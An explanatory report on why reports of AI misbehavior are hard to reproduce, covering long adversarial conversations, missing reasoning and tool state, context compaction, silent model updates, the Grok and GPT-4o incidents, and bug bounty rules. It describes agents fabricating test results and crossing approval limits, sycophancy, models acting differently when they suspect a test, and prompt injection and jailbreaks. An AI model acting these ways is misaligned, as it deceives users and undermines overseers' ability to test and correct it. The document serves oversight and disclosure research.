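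In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured such a decline in three fairly small models with public weights. Another copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for harmful medical or weapons information, and an automated classifier labeled each reply safe or unsafe. Depending on the model and topic, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of 51st replies.

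The classifier generally rated the simulated user's messages as milder over time, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely, though they caution that a mild message can still pursue a harmful goal indirectly. Their results provide little evidence about ordinary users, who are not trying to break the model, or about the largest commercial models, which they did not test.

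OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The post does not give the underlying rates, so readers cannot tell how often the safeguards still fail.

OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier conversations that it keeps for a limited time and that the model can use in later ones if there is a serious safety concern. These notes may help the model respond well, but they also mean that a complete copy of one chat may no longer contain everything that shaped the model's replies.

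### What a reporter cannot hand over

A user who saves all the visible text of an agent session still lacks much of what the model received. The missing text often includes the model's reasoning, which many models generate before they answer or act. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's automated graders the full reasoning when checking for misaligned behavior, and noted that the public has no access to it. The reasoning may reveal whether the coding assistant planned to skip the tests or lost track of whether it had run them. It can also affect later steps, as when the Claude Code bug discarded the agent's earlier reasoning and made it forgetful.

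Files and tool results are even harder to recover, because they may have changed by the time a triager looks. Williams and colleagues write that a typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change things outside the conversation, and that rebuilding this state exactly can be "practically infeasible". They also observe that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior. A rerun in which every tool works may therefore remove the trigger.

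Williams and colleagues tried to get around this by having another model imitate the tools. They showed a third model a real continuation of a session and a simulated one, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra help. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the imitator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. The researchers used only sessions from OpenAI's own employees for which they had the full state of the code, and outside reporters rarely have such records.

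Even with good records, a rerun may not repeat the failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that took unwanted actions the company's existing evaluations had not captured. To test new safeguards, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI cautions in a footnote that the replays would not necessarily lead to the same misaligned action every time, because of randomness and because it could not reconstruct the environment perfectly.

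In long sessions, the visible log can also differ from what the model received. When the history grows long, agent software often pauses, has a model write a summary, and continues from the summary alone. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this step, called compaction, as a routine part of long agent runs that software often triggers well before the context is full. A person scrolling back through the session may still see every message.

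*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested what happens when the summary omits a limit on what the agent may do. In one case, an agent had to restore a failing service but was supposed to wait for the release owner's approval. The summary kept the goal and mentioned an earlier version that the agent could restore, but omitted the approval requirement, and the agent went ahead without approval. Across the experiments, agents crossed such limits 87% of the time when the summary omitted them and never when it included them.

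When a long session has been summarized and the summary omits an instruction, a triager who pastes the full log into a new session restores that instruction, and the agent will then probably obey it. The triager would see the agent follow an instruction that the user had accurately reported it ignored. To reproduce the failure, the triager needs the summary, which may exist only in the developer's logs.

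Users may also have good reasons not to send everything. A long coding session can contain passwords and an employer's source code, and the conversations that OpenAI worried about in 2025 contain people's accounts of their mental health. Removing private details changes the context, and nobody can tell in advance whether the failure depended on them. Developers face limits too. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they had to leave out chats with file attachments for technical reasons.

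Google has had similar difficulties in its bug bounty. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) list attacks spread over several turns among the things that make reports harder to reproduce. Even a well-written report with a clear screen recording was sometimes not enough to reproduce the problem. They planned to look for ways to collect the necessary technical details while protecting users' privacy.

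### When the rerun looks like a test

A rebuilt session may also differ from the original in ways the model can detect. For example, the triager may use an almost empty project, a made-up customer, and a request that goes straight to the suspected failure. Models can often recognize such artificial situations, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave better when they do.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. It showed them 746 transcripts and asked up to five questions about each. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The newest model from each closed-weight developer did better than its predecessors.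 Because the models were prompted to judge each transcript, the scores do not measure how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it then acts differently.

Williams and colleagues' results are more useful for triage because they included real conversations in which the researchers kept the beginning and generated only the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT traffic. For specially built evaluations, the share was between 98.9% and 100%. The model's reasoning often mentioned obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

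A triager who writes a short imitation of the user's conversation may therefore alert the model that it is being tested, which is unlikely if the triager continues the original conversation. However, none of these researchers studied triagers, and a retyped customer request probably looks less artificial than a standard coding benchmark.

Researchers disagree about how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. Anthropic found that suppressing signs of test awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 made misaligned actions more likely in some cases, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements of test awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the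 models' answers. An experiment on written statements could miss cases where a model recognizes a test without writing that down.

*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, includes evidence for both views. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected it was being tested and in 39% of the others. This is a correlation, and the episodes that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. In one episode, a model suspected a test, considered that the right answer might be to refuse, decided that the evaluators probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

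Test recognition can thus make a failure less or more likely to appear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often stated that it was being tested. When a typical customer's report can't be reproduced, missing history is probably a more common cause than test recognition. Recognition matters most for conduct that a model might avoid under observation, such as deceiving a user or bypassing a restriction. Ten clean runs in an obviously artificial setup are weak evidence against a report of that kind.

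## Failures tied to system prompts, account settings and model versions

A triager who has the user's complete transcript can still be testing a different system. A name such as GPT-4o or Grok refers to a product or a family of models, and the company can change much of the underlying system without changing the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studies changes that affect what users experience but that the company does not disclose for a named version and date. An unannounced change to a safety filter counts, even if the model stays the same.

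### Between the name and the user

The table compares two sessions with the same model name and the same request. Any one of the differences could make a failure appear for the user but not for the triager.

| What differs | The user's session | The triager's session |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The instructions in force on Monday | Instructions that engineers edited on Tuesday |
| Deploying company's instructions | A code editor adds a request for short, upbeat summaries | The model runs without that request |
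| Memory | Notes from months of earlier chats | A new account with no notes |
| Safety filter | No filter checks the reply | A filter blocks the reply |
| Routing | Software passes the message to one model | Software passes it to another |
| Staged test | The account is in a group trying a new version | The account has the old version |
| Region | One country's rules and features apply | Another country's apply |
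| Access | A phone or web app | The API |
| Reasoning setting | Off, to save time and money | On |

When one company builds a product on another's model, neither company may be able to explain a failure on its own. Suppose a code editor reports false test results, and its instructions ask the model for upbeat summaries. The model developer's triager may never see those instructions. The editor's staff can reproduce the false results but can't easily tell whether the model or the request for upbeat summaries caused them.

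A user's stored memories are hard to copy because they belong to one account. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that stored memories sometimes worsened a model's sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), although OpenAI had no evidence that they did so broadly. A triager using a new test account would not have the user's memories and would miss any failure that depends on them.

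Filters and numerical settings can differ between hosts of the same model. Microsoft's Azure cloud filters content by default for OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter, according to Abraham and Bucknall. The number format a host uses can affect a model's answers, but not every host discloses it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI, which runs other developers' models, disclosed the format it used for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, while its competitor Groq did not.

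*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from the ChatGPT app with replies from the API, using the API model names that OpenAI offered for testing the app's models. For each combination of model and access method, another model played a trusting user drawn to conspiracies, grand theories or manic ideas in 14 conversations of 20 turns. Research assistants copied the messages into the app by hand and graded each reply for behavior such as reinforcing delusions or referring the user to help.

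GPT-4o scored 12.7 for harmful behavior through the API and 7.4 in the app, where it also referred users to outside help about 40 times as often. GPT-5 scored slightly worse in the app than through the API, but the difference could be chance because there were so few conversations. The GPT-4o result means a triager using the API could also make the opposite mistake, by confirming a failure that is much rarer in the app.

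Routing may explain part of such gaps. OpenAI had announced that it might route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this happened through the API. A user who selected GPT-4o could therefore have received a reply from a different model. In that case, a triager who sent the same message to GPT-4o through the API would not have tested the model that produced the reply.

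Turning reasoning on can also hide a failure. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. He then tested it for other behavior, such as seeking resources it did not need. With reasoning on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice, and its behavior changed only when the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the misbehavior grew steadily with the harmful share. Kaplan deliberately induced the problem in small models, so the result is weak evidence about commercial products. But it gives triagers good reason to test both settings when a report omits the one the user had.

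There is less evidence about failures tied to staged tests or a user's region. OpenAI tries candidate updates on a small number of users before release, and those users may not know they have a different model. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that a user's location matters because of local laws, which could lead a company to restrict an answer or feature in only one country.

### Grok's changed instructions

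Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In May 2025 it began answering unrelated questions with comments about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI blamed an unauthorized change made to the prompt for Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review every change.

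Grok also questioned the Holocaust's death toll that month. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible. Someone who reported Grok's answer could not have known whether it would disappear when xAI restored the prompt.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to the software around the model had restored a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The instructions stayed in force for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot.

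xAI's engineers looked for the cause with ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the behavior stops. They blamed three instructions. One encouraged bluntness without fear of offending "politically correct" people, another asked Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, and a third asked for engaging, humanlike replies. According to xAI, these led Grok to reinforce hateful posts already in a thread. A triager who asked Grok a neutral question in a new thread might therefore have seen nothing wrong, even during those 16 hours.

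xAI removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it, and Grok resumed posting. Because xAI changed several things at once, Grok's improvement doesn't show which change was responsible. The ablations are better evidence, but xAI's statement did not include their results in a form that outsiders could check.

A week later, an outsider could still have read saved copies of the public replies, but could not have run the same system. In mid-July the programmer Simon Willison checked the prompts that xAI had been publishing since May, and he reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in their history. An outsider could have pasted the three quoted lines into a new prompt for a Grok model. This test might show that these instructions can cause hateful replies, but it would lack the rest of the original prompt and the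 faulty software.

The incident also contributed to a later failure. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, and in some cases it found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. xAI changed the prompt and posted the details on GitHub (Willison, 2025). Anyone who repeated the surname question after the change would have been testing different instructions, and perhaps getting different search results. But the published change at least let outsiders see what xAI had altered.

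### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's published dates for the release and its reversal show that more than one version of the model was called GPT-4o within a week.

| Date | What ChatGPT users got as "GPT-4o" |
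|---|---|
| Before April 24 | The earlier version, except for a small test group that had the update |
| April 24–25 | The earlier version or the update, as the release spread |
| April 25 to late on April 27 | The update |
| Late on April 27 to April 28 | The update with a changed system prompt to reduce the sycophancy |
| April 28 to about April 29 | The update or the earlier version, as OpenAI reversed the release |
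| Afterward | The earlier version |

If a user complained on Saturday, April 26, and a triager tried the same message on Monday morning, the system prompt would have been different. By Wednesday the model would have been different too. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it to users in advance, a decision it later called an error.

OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. A triager who checked complaints against those tests would have found little to support the complaints.

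The reversal is good evidence that the update caused the problem, because the behavior changed after the update and changed back when OpenAI withdrew it. It does not show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had looked harmless separately may have produced sycophancy together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers.

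A week after the release, outsiders using ChatGPT would have reached the earlier version. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's hidden system prompt during the incident and again after the rollback. Comparing the two prompts could reveal edits to the instructions. But running the old prompt on the restored model would probably not have reproduced the behavior in full, because OpenAI traced it mainly to training. The best evidence outsiders still had was users' screenshots and saved chats, and OpenAI's public admission made these much easier to believe.

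### Names that point to changing models

Developers commonly offer two kinds of model name through an API. A snapshot name refers to a fixed version and often includes a date, as in gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a more convenient name that the company can redirect to a newer version. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat pointed to ten successive documented releases between May 2024 and late 2025, so a report that gives only that name and no date could refer to any of them.

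Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API. All nine gave their models versioned or dated names, but only five documented a way to select a fixed version, and only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias currently pointed to. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed the dated snapshot behind it. This result matters most for flaw reports, because ordinary users cannot supply the exact version even if a form asks for it. One researcher did the scoring and a coauthor checked the evidence, so individual scores may be debatable.

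Published safety tests can have the same problem. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 names gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking but doesn't identify their dated snapshots. A user who believes the model's behavior contradicts the published results can't show that it came from the version OpenAI tested. Anthropic came closest to solving this by naming a fixed snapshot in its document for Claude Opus 4.7, but no company in the sample gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model it had tested.

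*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The June version of GPT-4 often ignored a request to reason step by step and just answered "No".

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University criticized the study because its original math test contained only prime numbers, as TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023) explains. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored perfectly. They argued that the March version mostly guessed "prime" and the June version mostly guessed "composite", and the apparent decline disappeared when they tested composite numbers. The 84% and 51% figures come from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites.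 On that test, the March version classified most primes and most composites correctly, which doesn't fit the idea that it was only guessing, but the June version did call nearly every number composite.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that the model's behavior had changed but that there was no evidence the model had lost an ability, since slightly different prompts might still bring it out. A change in behavior alone can make a flaw report hard to reproduce. A user whose prompt worked in March would have seen a real failure in June, but a triager who worded the question differently might not have seen it.

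Chen and his coauthors could make this comparison because OpenAI still offered both snapshots. An alias doesn't give researchers access to earlier versions. Kirgis and colleagues tested the alias gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025 and compared their results with those of an existing benchmark from August. In August, harmful behavior outweighed helpful behavior by about ten to one. In October, the proportions were roughly reversed. Differences between the two test setups might explain some of this, but GPT-4o's results barely changed between the same two dates, so a change to the GPT-5 model or the system around it is the more likely cause.

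Snapshots last longer than aliases, but companies eventually retire them, on dates that vary by host. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. Cohere retired a March 2024 version of its Command R model in September 2025, and Bedrock scheduled it to remain for another eleven months. During such a gap, a reporter might be able to reproduce a failure through Amazon but not through the developer's own API. Amazon's filters and settings could differ, though, so an unsuccessful attempt there would prove little.

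The hosting company Replicate keeps old versions of models available and labels each with a code computed from its contents. Someone who records the code can later confirm that the model is identical to the one they tested. Abraham and Bucknall found no other company in their sample that offered this.

### Detecting unannounced changes

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change that a company has not announced, but they need measurements from before the change. *You've Changed* (2025) collects text from a model at different times and applies a standard statistical test to features of the language. The method can tell many models apart and detect some subtle changes to their instructions.

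Cheaper methods make continuous monitoring practical. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly requests a single token and records the probabilities that the API reports, which shift when the model changes. The researchers estimated its cost at $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an earlier method. They checked 189 API services from 10 companies every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services.

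All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models. A host can change such a model's number format or the software that runs it, even though users might expect the model to stay the same because its weights are public. When the researchers asked about the suspected changes, two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details. Nebius added that it made changes regularly.

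Many APIs do not report token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that detects model changes from the output alone. It uses prompts that produce a near tie between two tokens, so even a small change to the model shows up in how often each appears. The researchers demonstrated the method on 131 API services at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable alternatives.

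These methods can support a user's report by showing that something changed between the failure and the triager's test, but they do not show what changed or whether the misbehavior became more or less common. They all monitor APIs, so they may miss a change to an app's memory, routing or filters. Contracts can also discourage such testing. Of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, six had terms that either banned benchmarking or restricted competitive use so broadly that the restriction might cover benchmarking.

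### Identifying the system in a report

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the version, access channel and location, but most reporting forms have no separate fields for these. The name "Claude" alone covers several model families and versions, with extended reasoning on or off. However, more fields make a form slower to complete, and people who tried an early version of the researchers' form asked for an "unknown" option.

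Most chatbot users would need that option for the version, but they can usually give the date and time, the product, the country, and whether memory or extended reasoning was on. A developer that keeps good records could use the time of the conversation to look up the version, system prompt and test group. The request ID that Cursor's staff asked for could help in a similar way if the company still has the matching log.

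Without these details, a triager who can't reproduce a failure has at least three possible explanations. The report may have been wrong. The developer may have fixed the fault, perhaps unknowingly. Or the failure may still occur, but an update has changed the wording or settings needed to trigger it. Google's bug bounty staff have seen issues disappear and later return as models change, according to Brown and Jaycox.

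A developer could start to separate these explanations by restoring the user's configuration. If the failure appears there but not in the current product, the report was accurate, and the developer still has to vary the wording and settings in the current product to check whether the failure is gone. If the failure doesn't appear in the old configuration either, the report may be wrong or the failure may be rare. An outside reporter can rarely run this comparison, because only the company has the old prompt, filters and routing rules, and often only it has the old model.

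## What developers' triage rules require

Developers hold the old prompts, logs and model versions that could settle many disputed reports, but their rules mostly make the reporter prove the failure. Developers also reject many reports before anyone tries to reproduce them, because their programs don't cover the kind of failure reported.

### OpenAI's 50% threshold

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for abuse and safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. In the announcement, OpenAI sets a different condition for each kind of agent failure.

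| What the agent does | Condition |
|---|---|
| Obeys text planted by an attacker, and takes a harmful action or leaks the user's data | The attack works reliably, at least 50% of the time |
| Takes a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website | It does so at scale |
| Takes some other potentially harmful action | The report indicates plausible and material harm |

The first row describes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent will read. OpenAI applies the 50% figure only to this attack, but ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* lists several kinds of risk and then gives the figure as if it covered them all. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, criticizes the figure as if it were a condition for every report.

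A report about an agent that deletes a customer's files without an attacker's help therefore doesn't have to show that this happens in half of all attempts, but it still has to meet the program's general rules. According to ITPro, the issue must be consistently reproducible, must come from a design or implementation fault that an attacker could abuse to cause material harm, and must have clear steps that would address it. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* also describes consistent reproducibility as a condition for rewards of up to $7,500.

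According to an exception quoted in the forum post, OpenAI will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", but the researcher has to show that the result was not "a one-off fluke". A failure that recurs at a low rate could therefore qualify, but a single sighting hardly could. Someone who saw an agent delete files once, and can't make it happen again, has no obvious way to show that it wasn't a fluke.

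The 50% condition is also imprecise, because the announcement doesn't say how many attempts it covers. Two successes in four attempts and fifty in a hundred both seem to qualify, although the second is much stronger evidence. The announcement also doesn't say whether each attempt must start in a new session or whether the reporter may reword the planted text between attempts.

A report of a coding assistant inventing test results would probably be ineligible on other grounds, since no attacker is involved. The forum post's list of eligible failures does include agent actions that mislead the user, which comes closer, but the assistant's false summary describes actions it never took. In a 2024 copy of the rules for its separate security bounty, OpenAI excluded nearly all problems with the content of a model's answers, including hallucinations (statements that a model makes up), and sent people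 to a feedback form instead. OpenAI explained that such problems are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly.

According to the forum post, the safety program had rewarded six reports by about June 2026, and its recent payouts averaged $250, the minimum. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the security bounty had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and the safety program's launch. The safety program is newer and narrower, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the reproducibility rule. The forum post says that OpenAI's systems were most likely already fairly robust, but that outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected and why.

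### Google's once-in-a-hundred problem

Google announced rewards for bugs in its generative AI products in October 2023. Over the following year it received more than 140 reports and paid more than $50,000, according to Brown and Jaycox. About one report in six led a product team to make a change, which is similar to the rate across all of Google's bounty programs. Brown and Jaycox don't break down the rest. Some may have been mistaken, duplicated or out of scope, and others may have described real failures that staff could not reproduce.

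Google's bounty staff try to reproduce an issue or generate logs of it before passing the report to product teams, who need details they can act on. When the attempt fails, Brown and Jaycox write, staff can't know whether they are doing something wrong, whether the report is mistaken, or whether the issue occurs "about once every hundred times" and they should keep trying. This uncertainty remains even when they use the same request, model and configuration as the reporter. Brown and Jaycox don't say how many attempts staff must make before they can stop.

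Brown and Jaycox cite these difficulties as one reason they carefully chose which reports Google's program would accept. Another was the difficulty of defining a bug in a system that people instruct in ordinary language. They excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, for other reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays the first person to report a problem, and there may be an endless supply of them.

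In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a separate program, with one set of rules for security and abuse. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) reports that Google had by then paid more than $430,000 for AI-related issues. The largest base reward in the new program is $20,000, for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Bonuses can raise a payment to $30,000.

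Most of the misbehavior an ordinary user might notice was outside the program's scope. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists hallucinations as excluded and quotes Google's request that people report jailbreaks and "alignment issues" through its in-product feedback tools. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that these tools record details Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior, such as the user's context and the model version.

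That is an advantage, because customers usually can't look up the exact version themselves. Google also doesn't ask the customer to make the failure happen twice. But the customer may never learn what happened to the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, tried the thumbs-down button and found that Google neither acknowledged their feedback nor gave them a way to track it. They were looking for a way to report dangerous jailbreaks, which requires describing the method in detail, and the form had no place for that. For a single bad answer, the button may still be the better option.

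### Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Anthropic pays mainly for universal jailbreaks, single techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. The forum post describes a program that offers up to $35,000 for new techniques that get a Claude model to answer a predetermined set of dangerous biology questions. This requires a form of behavioral reproduction, because the technique has to work on multiple questions. Researchers must apply or be invited, and they must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that Anthropic grades submissions against criteria the researchers cannot see, so a participant can't know in advance how reliable a technique has to be.

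Anthropic has a separate program for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. Anyone may report one that works on Claude Fable 5. Reporters aren't paid and don't have to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they may publish the jailbreak after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. Both programs are for people who set out to defeat safeguards, so neither suits a customer whose assistant fabricated a result on its own.

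*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes a broader invitation from Anthropic, which says it "actively seek[s] any reports on model safety concerns". It also quotes stricter wording from other companies. Microsoft describes one class of attack as inputs that produce a "deterministic, but highly unexpected output". Taken literally, this means the attack must work 100% of the time, and sampling alone could make a real attack fall short of that. Microsoft may only have meant that the attack works dependably, and the wording covers one kind of attack, not everything the company accepts. Meta excludes some issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced", but the quoted passage gives no percentage.

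The bounty rules at xAI, now called SpaceXAI, put "model issues" out of scope and direct people to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one person's experience, but it shows how little a reporter can conclude from silence. He could not tell whether the company had tried and failed to reproduce the jailbreak, had confirmed and fixed it, or had never opened his message.

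Some developers offered even less. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* listed no bounty for universal jailbreaks at DeepSeek and described Meta's programs as limited to privacy and security issues.

### Failures that programs exclude by type

A program can reject a report because staff couldn't reproduce the failure or because the program doesn't cover that kind of failure. Better evidence might help the reporter in the first case but won't in the second.

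The widest survey of such exclusions is by Piao and colleagues, who took 264 companies from the AI product lists of Gartner, a market research firm, and searched for each company's rules on reporting vulnerabilities. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI problems in their policies. The researchers sorted the relevant passages by topic after two of them independently coded a sample of 100 and largely agreed. Their data end in August 2025, before Google's new program and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty began.

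The table shows how many policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of problem.

| Type of problem | Accept | Exclude | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 | 14% |

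The numbers are small enough that a change by one company would shift some of the percentages considerably, but the pattern is still fairly clear. Companies accept reports of AI problems that resemble ordinary security breaches and are much less willing to accept complaints about what a model says. An invented test report would probably count as a hallucination, and only one of the seven policies that mention hallucinations accepts reports of them.

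Piao and colleagues counted the reasons companies gave for their exclusions. The most common were insufficient evidence of impact (eight) and the view that the behavior is normal for a model (seven), followed by lack of reproducibility (five), acceptance of the risk as low (four), and inability to patch the problem (two). The written rules alone suggest that a report of misbehavior is more likely to be rejected for its type than because nobody could reproduce it. But these figures count reasons in policies, not rejected reports. A company can close a report as not reproducible even if its policy never mentions reproducibility, because bounty platforms such as Bugcrowd provide that label.

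Scope and reproducibility are also connected. Google's trouble with reproducing reports helped determine its scope, as Brown and Jaycox acknowledge. But among nine companies that actively encourage AI reports, Piao and colleagues found four instances in which a company made an exception to its exclusions for problems that were reproducible or had a strong demonstration. A reporter who can trigger a failure at will may therefore get an excluded type of problem accepted when someone who saw the same failure once cannot.

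Another 115 of the companies accept vulnerability reports but don't mention AI in their rules, so reporters can't tell whether AI problems are covered. This is true even for the 49 whose hosting platform has added AI categories to the submission form. Cursor, whose users complained about false claims of finished work, has no AI rules, but it has patched an AI vulnerability in which planted text could make its agent run an attacker's code.

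### How a closed report affects the reporter

Bounty platforms track how each researcher's reports turn out. On HackerOne, a company can close an unsuccessful report as "Informative", meaning the information may be useful but calls for no action, or as "Not Applicable", meaning the report isn't valid. HackerOne has traditionally left a researcher's reputation score unchanged after an "Informative" closure and lowered it after a "Not Applicable" one. A researcher who describes a real failure that the triager didn't see can therefore lose reputation if the company chooses "Not Applicable".

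Bugcrowd counts "Not Reproducible" reports as rejected. It gives findings that are only informational a severity rating of P5. Under the 2024 rules of OpenAI's security bounty, P5 findings earned no money or points.

Researchers with poor records can lose later work, because platforms consider past results when inviting people to private programs. Piao and colleagues found ten companies whose programs were open only to invited researchers. A researcher with a good record who sees a model misbehave once and can't reproduce it may sensibly decide not to report it, because writing the report takes time, the chance of payment is small, and the report could harm that record.

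It is hard to measure how often people decide not to report a failure, because unfiled reports aren't recorded. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which bug hunters consistently complained about slow responses, disputes over severity and limited feedback, all of which are likely when a failure is hard to reproduce. If the labels discourage anyone, it is mainly experienced researchers, because ordinary customers have no score to protect. These researchers are also the most likely to document a failure well.

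### The case for strict rules

Triage takes skilled people's time, and AI has made reports much easier to write. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes the effect on the software company's HackerOne bounty program, which received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At that rate, six months of reports would take one engineer between 17 and 35 full-time weeks. Most of the analysts' time goes to reports that they close as informative or not applicable.

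Other programs have stopped taking some or all reports. In October 2026, Google suspended most of its bounty for open-source software until 2027. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Google had already warned in March about AI-generated reports of bugs that didn't exist (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The Internet Bug Bounty, a program for widely shared software, also paused new submissions, SecurityWeek reports. The maintainers of curl, a common tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in early 2026.

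These programs mainly cover faults in ordinary software, where a failed reproduction is stronger evidence against a report than it is with a model. But the same people may have to handle reports about both software and models, as OpenAI's bounty teams do, and they don't have time to investigate every screenshot at length.

A reporter can also fake a transcript, edit a web page before taking a screenshot, or leave out the message that told the model to play a villain. Honest reporters sometimes misread what they see. For example, OpenAI's 2024 rules list cases in which a model only pretends to reveal secrets or to be a computer running code. A triager who can reproduce the behavior independently doesn't have to trust the reporter's account of how it came about.

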